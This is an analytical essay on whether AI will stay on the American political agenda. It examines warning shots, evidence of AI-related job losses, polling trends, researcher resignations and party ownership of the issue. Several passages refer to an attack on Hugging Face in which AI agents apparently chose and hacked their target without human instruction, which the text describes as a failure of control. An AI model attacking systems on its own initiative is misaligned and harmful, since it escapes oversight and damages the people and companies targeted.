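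The Sputnik case supports the claim that shocks move governments, but it is a poor model for anyone who wants AI to slow down, because Americans responded by spending more on science to catch up with a rival. A powerful AI attack could produce the same reaction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

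*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an effective warning would have to come early enough for people to act, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and be unexpected enough to change minds. Otherwise people may get used to each new development without ever becoming alarmed. The attack on Hugging Face came early and happened fast, but it made a strong impression mainly on people who already followed AI, who were also the least likely to be surprised by it.

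Some skeptics doubt that the public would draw the intended lesson. The agents chose their target without instructions from a human attacker, which many safety researchers saw as a failure of control. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented the hack as a warning to the people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter in August about the threat of AI-powered cyberattacks. Better defenses would also help against escaped agents, but a company can sign the letter without accepting any limit on the systems it builds. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported a cruder disagreement over whether OpenAI's announcement was a confession or an advertisement for its models' capabilities.

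The public can also blame the people who use AI instead of the AI itself. CBS News found that people worry more about others using AI to cause harm than about AI acting alone, and Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, drew the same conclusion from his university's poll. An incident involving both a criminal and a badly controlled model would probably become a story about the criminal. This is often reasonable, since somebody who releases a pathogen deserves the blame. But the public could then remain very worried about crime, terrorism or China without worrying any more about how companies build AI.

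People may get used to AI incidents if they are frequent and mild. By September 2026, an agent breaking into a website was no longer new, and each case without serious damage made the next one easier to ignore. The flat Reuters/Ipsos figure is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because people who have got used to a danger would give the same answers as people who always believed in it. A better test would be whether coverage and concern are much weaker after the fifth similar incident than after the first.

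Even a warning that everyone understood might not produce a good response. Soares (2022) argues in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that governments did not prepare adequately for worse biological threats even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. This example is strong evidence that a disaster does not guarantee competent policy, but weaker evidence about public concern, which rose enormously during the pandemic and then collapsed.

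*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* offers an explanation close to Birkland's. It argues that earlier warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening, and that people respond to an event according to the understanding they already have. Its example is ChatGPT, which was alarming to someone who had spent years thinking about what such a system would imply. *Preparing for a warning shot* draws the practical conclusion that people should plan for incidents in advance, especially ambiguous ones. When the tanker ran aground in 1989, environmental groups had already written their proposals.

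Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the July attack, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Further disclosures followed within weeks, though several concerned attacks from before July. If visible incidents become rarer, each will be more newsworthy, but campaigners will have fewer to cite as evidence of a pattern.

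## Would large-scale job losses make AI a permanent political issue?

Losing a job, or failing to find one, is a more personal harm than an attack on a software company, and it could affect millions of people. But for job losses to make AI a permanent political issue, six things would have to happen in turn. AI would have to eliminate many jobs, and the public would have to notice. People would have to blame AI instead of trade, immigrants or the business cycle, and expect the government to do something about it. A party would have to offer a remedy that won votes, and the issue would have to outlive the next economic recovery. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, a number made up for illustration, the chance of all six would be only about 26%.

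### Has AI taken jobs?

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026, when the jobless rate was about 4.1%. The clearest sign of damage was among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They compared occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

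The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some of the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. This concentration is the best evidence that AI is involved, because neither remote work nor high interest rates would obviously produce it.

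Government survey data look much less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports a rate of 7.3% for graduates aged 22 to 25, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. The rate did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly 2 percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase.

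Both results can be right because they measure different things. A computer science graduate who can't find programming work might take a job at a hotel reception desk. He adds to the gap in the payroll records because he isn't working in software, but he doesn't raise the unemployment rate. He may still be badly off, and people like him are harder to count when judging the political effect of job losses.

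Other studies disagree about which workers have been hurt and why. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The drop in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, which casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since few firms could have reorganized their work around it so quickly. The Harvard economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to six months before the release and blames remote work, which makes inexperienced staff harder to train. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argued that AI was probably not responsible, because unemployment had risen for young people with and without degrees.

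AI also threatens workers without degrees, which weakens that argument. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that 37% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree, many of them in office and administrative jobs. In its data, the decline in employment was among young workers without degrees. The number of graduates in exposed jobs rose, but their unemployment rate also rose, by 0.55 percentage points, which suggests that more of them were both finding and losing jobs.

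Wider data show little effect so far. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found no relationship between American industries' exposure to AI and the jobs they created or lost up to early 2026. Their economic model predicts this if firms adopt AI slowly, but they caution that the result would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Both researchers work at micro1, an AI company.

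Managers expect the effect to grow. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. On average, they expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, and their hiring of entry-level staff significantly more. In an experiment within the survey, they were much less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone when the work called for judgment than when it was routine. Managers can be wrong about their own plans. Fairlie and Wu similarly warned, according to Infobae, that graduates in 2027 and later could suffer more if firms keep using AI more intensively.

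### Layoffs make news, but missing vacancies do not

An insurance company with 300 claims clerks could halve that staff by dismissing 150 at once. Federal law would generally require it to give the workers and local officials 60 days' notice, and a newspaper would have a number, a date and people to interview. If 60 clerks leave in an ordinary year, the company could instead stop replacing them and be down to 150 after two and a half years. It would dismiss nobody, and no law would require it to announce the jobs it left unfilled.

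In the ADP records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed employers were hiring fewer young people, with no similar rise in departures. So far, this seems to leave little that could serve as a focusing event, because the people affected are spread across workplaces and time and may not know that AI affected them.

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) includes an interview with Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications since the previous September and had about 19 interviews but no offers. She thought AI might be part of the reason, but an applicant can't know which of 450 employers would have hired someone for the same work in 2021.

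The size of the loss also depends on how quickly AI is adopted. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid working hours by 4.6% at once. The same improvement spread over seven years produces a dip of only a quarter of a percent, which closes after about seven years. If employers made the cuts entirely in jobs, roughly 7 million American jobs would be lost in the first case and 400,000 in the second. Losing 7 million jobs would be a national emergency, while a loss of 400,000 would be hard to notice in employment reports, which move by similar amounts for other reasons. The result depends on the model's assumptions, particularly how quickly companies expand again after their costs fall, but the contrast is useful even if the figures are inexact.

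Job losses from AI could also look worse to the public at first than they turn out to be. Payroll statistics promptly record the jobs lost when a department closes, but they can't count jobs at new companies until those companies start hiring. Esposito and Zhang argue that such statistics can overstate the damage for years. In the computing era, firms founded in 1978 or later provided about 42% of American payroll employment by 1998, but a survey in 1980 could not have counted those future jobs. AI would be more likely to become a political issue while the losses were obvious and the gains were not, even if employment later recovered completely.

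### Workers expect losses, mostly for other people

Many Americans already blame AI for hurting the job market, though the economic evidence isn't settled. NPR cited a ZipRecruiter survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, according to WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*. In October's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to workers.

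Gallup's question about people's own jobs is a stricter test. In 2017, when Gallup first asked it, 13% of workers worried that technology would soon make their job obsolete. Saad reported a record 27% for August 2026. During the year in which the figure rose to that level, worry about layoffs, shorter hours, lower wages and reduced benefits was largely stable, so the increase was not simply part of a general rise in economic anxiety.

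The increase was uneven. Among college graduates, worry jumped from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, as ChatGPT and similar tools appeared. It was still about 19% in 2025, which is consistent with a rising baseline of concern, and then rose to 25%. Younger workers account for much of the long-term change. Saad found that 34% of workers under 45 were worried, compared with 19% of those 45 and older, though the two groups had been about equally worried in 2017 and 2018.

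Few workers expect to lose their jobs soon. In other Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, usually only 3% to 4% said their job was very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reports that 18% thought this at least somewhat likely in early 2026. Fox News found in November 2025 that 51% of employed voters considered AI good for their current job and 39% considered it bad. For their long-term careers, 43% considered it good and 48% bad.

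The wording of a survey question can also create worry. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* found in a March 2026 survey that 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about this happening for any reason. The first figure should be no higher than the second, since everyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. Mentioning AI apparently made people more anxious, so surveys that ask about AI and jobs together probably overstate how often people connect the two without being prompted.

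### Automation has moved votes without becoming an issue

Most economists think automation caused more of the decline in American manufacturing jobs than trade did, though they disagree about the exact shares. But the political scientist Diana Mutz, using national surveys and an experiment, found that the public tended to blame trade. Her paper, *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (2021), also found that this belief affected what people wanted the government to do. For example, a worker who thinks his job went to Mexico has a reason to support tariffs, but not a policy on robots.

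Elections show the same disconnection. *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, compared local labor markets and found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where industrial robots had spread more, even after accounting for trade and offshoring. The paper also estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Trump's combined margin in those states was under 80,000 votes, so even a small effect could have changed the result. That narrow margin also makes the conclusion sensitive to small errors in the estimate.

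Comparing places cannot show that the people who lost work were the ones who changed their votes. A 2021 study by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig looked instead at individual voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Automation might already have pushed some of them out of factories and into shops, so the researchers estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labor market before robots arrived. They then measured each person's exposure to automation by combining those estimates with how easily machines could do the jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration and several other explanations.

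Trump and Europe's radical right campaigned mainly on trade, immigration and national decline, not robots, but they gained votes from people whom automation had probably hurt. Large job losses from AI could therefore change who wins elections and still leave AI low on the public agenda, if politicians blamed the losses on more familiar causes.

In survey experiments, warnings about automation and AI have done little to change Americans' policy views. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* reported three such experiments. Workers who read about automation became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Zhang gave about 2,400 American adults different expert forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. An earlier date did little to increase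 support for government measures. These experiments are better evidence about the effect of warnings than about the effect of actual job losses, since reading a forecast is a mild experience compared with losing a job.

AI is also an easier political target than industrial robots because most people have used it. A clerk who sees a chatbot write the letters she used to write can easily connect AI to job losses. Some people may even blame AI for losses it did not cause. A company might prefer to attribute layoffs to new technology instead of poor sales, and a graduate who struggles to find work may blame AI after seeing it in the news. A mistaken belief that AI is taking jobs could draw as much public attention to AI as a correct one, at least until employment recovers.

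### What people want the government to do

Americans already want help for displaced workers. In the March survey by Blue Rose Research, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. When asked about priorities, 58% chose help for people who lose their jobs to AI, even if it limited technology companies' profits, while 20% chose incentives for innovation that might eliminate American jobs. The second option was phrased unattractively, and Blue Rose works for Democratic campaigns, so the 38-point gap may exaggerate the demand for help, though wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

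Respondents agree less on the remedy. Given three approaches, 54% wanted the government to make sure that new jobs were available, 17% wanted it to pay people directly and 15% wanted it to stay out. Creating jobs can mean retraining, public works, tax cuts or limits on AI, and each has different opponents. Candidates also promise jobs whenever unemployment is high, so a party could run on job creation without talking much about AI.

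The survey report included a test video script with a more dramatic offer: a guaranteed replacement job for anyone displaced by AI, with income protected up to $250,000, plus health care and housing. Blue Rose Research reported that videos with a populist message on AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Such tests measure people's answers just after they watch a video, before any opponent has told them what the plan would cost. In January 2026, the firm found that AI had gained more importance over a year than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

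### What two more points of unemployment might do

The recession that began in 2007 is one guide to how far job losses could move AI up the public agenda. In November 2008, fewer than 10% of Americans told Gallup that unemployment was the country's most important problem. The share rose to 31% in February 2010 (Gallup, *In U.S., Unemployment Jumps to Top Problem Status*, 2010) and peaked at 39% in September 2011 (Gallup, *Unemployment Re-Emerges as Most Important Problem in U.S*, 2011). It was still nearly one in four in February 2014 (Gallup, *Unemployment Rises to Top Problem in the U.S*), but fell to 7% by January 2015 (Gallup, 2015). The jobless rates below are the official monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

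| Month | Jobless rate | Named unemployment or jobs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 6.8% | Under 10% |
| January 2010 | 9.8% | 22% |
| February 2010 | 9.8% | 31% |
| February 2011 | 9.0% | 35% |
| August 2011 | 9.0% | 29% |
| September 2011 | 9.0% | 39% |
| February 2014 | 6.7% | Nearly 25% |
| January 2015 | 5.7% | 7% |

People seem to take time to start seeing high unemployment as the country's main problem, and more time to stop after it falls. The jobless rate peaked at 10.0% in October 2009, but mentions of unemployment as the main problem peaked almost two years later. In February 2014 the rate was slightly lower than in November 2008, yet more than twice as many people named unemployment.

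Politicians also affected how often people named unemployment. Mentions rose by 9 points between January and February 2010, and by 10 points between August and September 2011, though the jobless rate did not change either time. In both cases President Obama had just made jobs a priority. Gallup thought the government's attention was the likely reason for the second jump, which followed his announcement of a jobs bill. An issue can apparently reach the top of the agenda without either party having a clear advantage on it. Among those who named unemployment, 42% trusted the Republicans more and 40% trusted the Democrats.

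If the jobless rate rose from 4.1% to 6.1% and stayed there for a year, about 3.4 million more people would be out of work. A straight line between the January 2015 reading and the average of the three 2011 readings suggests that about 10% of Americans would name unemployment. The figure could be nearer 5%, because 7% or fewer named it in October 2008, when the rate was 6.5% and still climbing. It could also be 15% or more, as it was in June 2014, when the rate was 6.1% and falling.

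Only some of these people would mention AI. If a third of the 10% said something like "AI is taking our jobs", and Gallup counted those answers under technology, that category would gain about 3 points and reach nearly 4%. The gain would be only 1 point if 5% named unemployment and a fifth of them blamed AI, or 7 to 8 points if 15% named it and half of them blamed AI. The middle estimate of nearly 4% would be several times the 2026 average, but AI would still rank far below the problems that usually lead the list.

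The calculation assumes that people would react to unemployment as they did after 2008, even without a banking crisis. The shares of people who would blame AI are guesses, because AI has not caused a recession before. If Gallup counted answers about AI under unemployment rather than technology, its technology category would not change. The estimate might also be too low, because people who believe their jobs will never return could react more strongly than people waiting for a recovery.

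Unemployment was still a leading answer nearly five years after the recession officially ended in June 2009. A serious slump that began in 2027 or 2028 and that people blamed on AI would therefore probably keep AI prominent through 2029. But even the deepest slump since the 1930s did not permanently raise the share of Americans who name unemployment, which was only 1% in September 2026.

### How the automation scare of the 1960s ended

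The United States has already had a national debate about machines causing permanent unemployment. In February 1961, *Time* magazine wrote about "the automation jobless", and that May the unemployment rate reached 7.1%. President John F. Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers. In 1962, Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act to retrain people. In 1964, a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which argued that automation was breaking the link between work and income and that the government should guarantee everyone an income.

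This episode went further than the AI jobs debate had by 2026. The public could see the losses in factories and mines, prominent people blamed machines, and the president accepted responsibility for finding a remedy. In 1964, Johnson signed a law creating a national commission on automation. But a large tax cut that year encouraged spending, and the Vietnam War later added to it. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment was below 4%. The commission concluded that technology eliminated particular jobs, but that slow growth in demand had caused the high overall unemployment. It also recommended a minimum income for every family, which Congress did not enact.

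Full employment is the most likely reason the automation scare faded, because it removed the evidence for the main prediction. But civil rights, Vietnam and urban unrest were also competing for attention by 1966, and they might have displaced automation even with unemployment at 6%. The training programs survived for years but did not keep automation at the center of politics.

AI job losses would be more likely to remain an issue if employment did not recover. After earlier waves of technology, people moved into new kinds of work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. That history is a good reason to expect new work again, but the earlier machines could do only a limited range of tasks. If AI could also do most of the new jobs, a tax cut like the one in 1964 would raise output without bringing employment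 back, and workers would have little reason to stop blaming AI.

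## Would faster AI progress, or a stall, hold public attention?

A graduate who can't find work has a reason to think about AI every day. Most people, though, learn about a new AI model only when they use a product that does something new, see news of a milestone, or hear a warning from someone in the industry.

AI companies track progress mainly with benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing models, but a higher score seldom changes anything a casual user can see. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email gets a good answer from both last year's model and this year's, even if the new one can also find security flaws in a bank's software. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of the people building it worry that it could destroy humanity. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of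 Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 53% of voters said AI had made little difference to their lives.

People can sense the pace of AI progress without following benchmark scores. In March 2026, a slight majority of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

### The lasting effect of ChatGPT

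ChatGPT is the only AI product whose release clearly coincided with a lasting change in American opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% said it did, about the same as a year earlier. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since, as several generations of better models came out.

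| Date | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| Late 2024 | | 36% |
| June 2025 | 50% | |
| June 2026 | 52% | |
| September 2026 | | About 50% |

The April 2023 poll came within weeks of the letter asking AI laboratories to pause. YouGov (2023) conducted the November poll less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, and fear had fallen by 3 points. It fell another 7 points over the following year. On this measure, the effect of the 2023 warnings took more than a year to fade, much longer than a typical burst of news coverage lasts.

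One explanation is that people kept using ChatGPT after the warnings had left the front pages. But ChatGPT and the warnings arrived within the same few months, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Pew's question also doesn't measure whether people who were already concerned have become more so, which may be why Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found growing worry between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's figure stayed flat.

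Awareness of AI may be reaching its limit. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, but only to 48% by February 2026. Pew had slightly changed the question by then, so the last comparison is less certain.

### How opinion moved in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, made news in April 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides an unusually good test of its effect on public opinion, because the same 1,241 adults answered questions in February or March and again in June or July. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to just under 40%.

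Among people who answered both times, the 95% confidence interval for the change in pessimism ran from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. A lasting rise of 3 points or more is therefore unlikely, though a scare could have come and gone in the spring without showing up in the results. The survey could detect a large change, since opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

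Few Americans had direct experience of Anthropic's models. Surveys by Epoch AI (2026) and Ipsos in March and April found that between 3% and 4.4% of adults used Claude weekly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and often warns about AI, was not widely known either. In late April, half of Americans didn't know who he was, and another 24% had neither a good nor a bad opinion of him (Verasight, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026).

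The later events came too close together for monthly polls to separate their effects. In July, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that followed the attack on Hugging Face. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. On September 1, it rated its new model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. About a week later, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, and on September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Later that month, OpenAI paused training its most capable models.

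The September Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on September 20, after Astra's rating, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Most respondents had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, but there is little sign that it changed their minds. Views of AI were not clearly worse than in August. The belief that AI could threaten humankind was no more common in October, after both pauses, than in August 2025.

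A comparison across the whole year gives much the same result. In January, 6 in 10 voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly, 3 in 10 thought the pace was right and 6% thought it too slow. In the autumn, the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* put these groups at 64%, 27% and 8% of adults. The questions differed, and differences between pollsters can be larger than any change over the year. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the "too fast" group at 71%.

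Responses to Gallup's most-important-problem question hint that AI news slightly increases public attention. In the first nine months of 2026, technology reached 1% only in April, August and September, when AI was prominent in the news. Three such readings placed at random among the nine months would have a 1 in 84 chance of falling on exactly those three. But in hindsight it's easy to find a matching AI story for almost any month, and readings this small could easily be chance. If the April rise was real, it had disappeared by May.

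Search data can be just as hard to interpret. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on June 5, 2025, stayed high for about eight weeks and fell back abruptly on August 2, though no obvious event coincided with either change.

### One resignation, 100 million views

Coxon's post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. These figures are not counts of readers, since a view can be someone scrolling past, but the difference is still very large.

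Lichtenberg's first explanation is that opposition to data centers had prepared the audience. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was protesting against data centers. By September 2026, more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby, and governors of both parties had moved to restrict them. The timing fits, but the Annenberg survey suggests that anger about data centers did not simply spread to AI in general, because expectations of AI did not worsen as opposition to data centers jumped by 12 points. The anger might still have made people more willing to share a post that attacked AI companies.

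The second explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it to others, who do the same. Chance can start a cascade, for instance when a popular account shares one post and not another. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more right than Sharma. Because a cascade can depend on chance, the next resignation could attract very little attention.

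### Do repeated warnings lose their force?

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, responded to Coxon's post with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do. The argument behind such complaints is that a warning gets attention partly because it is new. When no disaster follows, some people conclude that the warning was exaggerated. Others still believe it but stop listening because they can't do anything about it. Psychologists call this weakening response habituation.

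YouGov's figure fell between 2023 and 2024, as you would expect from habituation. It then recovered to about half of Americans, which doesn't fit habituation, at least if habituation is permanent. The size of the audience for Coxon's resignation doesn't fit either. Lichtenberg counted it as at least the fifth prominent safety-related departure or joint statement since 2023, yet far more people saw it than any of the others.

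It also takes longer to disprove predictions about AI than most other warnings. Residents learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, and they remember the false alarms. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If nothing terrible has happened by 2029, that won't refute his estimate. But many people will remember only that somebody said AI could kill everyone, and may treat each year without a disaster as evidence against that claim.

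No experiment seems to have repeated AI warnings over months and measured whether people respond less each time. The nearest evidence comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for which Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Soares, whose organization campaigns against building superintelligent AI, argued there that it would threaten human survival, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in humanity's extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

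The change depended on how much people already knew. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. The average among ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two had changed their answers. Well-informed people may have become habituated to the arguments, or they may have already taken them into account. Their initial estimates were not noticeably lower than those of newcomers, which counts against the idea that repeated exposure had made them dismissive.

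These results are weak evidence about the general public. The participants had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. Participants answered immediately after the talk, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. Menon and Zhang's larger, randomized experiment is better evidence about the public, and the alarming forecasts it tested had little effect.

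### Warnings that cost something

A warning might be more persuasive when the person or company giving it has something to lose. An employee who resigns gives up a salary, and a company that stops training a model gives its rivals time to catch up. Critics find it harder to dismiss these actions as advertising.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Claiming that a product might kill everyone is an unusual way to sell it, but the claim does imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A pause is harder to explain as marketing, although a company could also pause to repair its reputation after an accident.

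Nobody has reliably measured whether OpenAI's pauses made its warnings more believable. The companies' calls for a slowdown did not win them much trust. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, as reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People can distrust a company's promises and still believe it when it admits to a danger. In a passage Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei conceded that most people see the promise that AI will cure cancer as deceptive, and wrote that only curing it would win back their trust.

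The public also wanted slower progress long before the companies asked for it. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), a YouGov survey for a group that favors caution, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good and 13% that it would be bad. A Politico poll, reported by The Blaze that month, found 48% for a pause and 31% against. The three questions differ too much to show a decline in support, but the results don't suggest that the company leaders won over many more people.

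### If progress stalls or AI shares collapse

A technical plateau and a fall in AI share prices could happen separately. Investors might sell because customers pay too little to cover the cost of data centers, even while the models keep improving.

A plateau might end public attention to AI risk, because many of the warnings depend on rapid progress. If models in 2028 were hardly better than those of 2026, talk of extinction by 2030 would look foolish, and skeptics would say that the companies had exaggerated the danger to sell their products. Journalists would have fewer startling models to write about, and worried employees would have less reason to resign. Fear of job losses might also ease. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects, so a stall that reassured workers could reduce other worries too.

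Public concern could also survive a stall, because many harms depend on how widely people use AI rather than on further breakthroughs. Companies could spend years replacing clerks with the models they already have, and criminals could keep using them for fraud. During a brief spell of pessimism in late 2025, prominent AI researchers doubted the path ahead and executives talked openly about a financial bubble, but most voters were still very worried about AI that December. This is weak evidence, because most voters had probably not heard about the doubts, and models that were much better at writing software soon changed the mood in the industry. A plateau lasting several years would test public concern more severely, and would probably weaken warnings of catastrophe more than complaints about jobs or fraud.

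A market crash would bring AI into the news immediately. Spending on data centers was supporting the American economy in 2026, so a sudden stop would eliminate construction jobs and reduce retirement savings. Most Americans told YouGov in February that companies were investing too much in AI, so the public already had an explanation for a crash. Politicians could blame the AI companies without mentioning superintelligence.

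People who lose savings in a crash usually worry about money, so a crash in AI stocks might anger voters without making them more afraid of AI. When the dot-com boom ended, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Congress passed a law on corporate accounting after scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the internet kept spreading. An AI crash could similarly lead to hearings about reckless investment and misleading accounts.

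## Will elections and party competition keep AI on the agenda?

Congress can respond to a crash, an accident or a wave of layoffs with a few weeks of hearings and then move on. Politicians return to an issue year after year mainly when they expect it to win votes or when their opponents force them to.

### Why some issues return at every election

In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), the political scientist John Petrocik explained how parties choose which issues to campaign on. A party owns an issue when voters think it would handle that issue better than its rivals would. This reputation usually comes from years of attention to a problem that matters to the party's own supporters. In the United States, Democrats have long had the better reputation on health care, and Republicans on crime. In Petrocik's account, candidates gain little by trying to reverse these reputations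 during a campaign, and do better by persuading voters that the election is about the issues their own party owns.

Petrocik also described temporary ownership of an issue, which he called a lease. When prices soar or a war goes badly under one party, the other can claim the issue without a long record on it. The lease ends when conditions improve, or when the challengers take office and start getting blamed themselves.

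Party conflict keeps an issue visible, but it can freeze opinion and policy. In 2008, both presidential nominees wanted to cap greenhouse-gas emissions. Republican leaders soon turned against the idea, voters largely followed their own parties, and new evidence then changed few minds. Democrats passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed many of them in 2025. The parties kept arguing about climate change, but only 1% of Americans named it as the country's top problem in September 2026.

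Agreement between the parties does not guarantee new laws. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) list AI bills that failed a few years earlier despite support from both parties, including bills on deceptive election material and high-risk systems. They partly blame the Senate's nine private meetings on AI, which left the public and the press with little idea of what the bills would do. Without a public argument, senators could let the bills die with little political risk.

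### Neither party owns AI

In the midterm exit poll, 43% of voters trusted neither party on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which 39% of adults gave a similar answer. The Fox News poll split 51% to 46% between the parties, so it probably did not offer "neither" as an option. People who pick a party when a pollster makes them choose can still have little confidence in it.

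Democrats may have a temporary advantage on the issue. The Associated Press reported that 67% of adults in the same AP-NORC survey disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, though many of them probably don't trust Democrats with it either. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, so Democrats could criticize him without first agreeing on a policy of their own.

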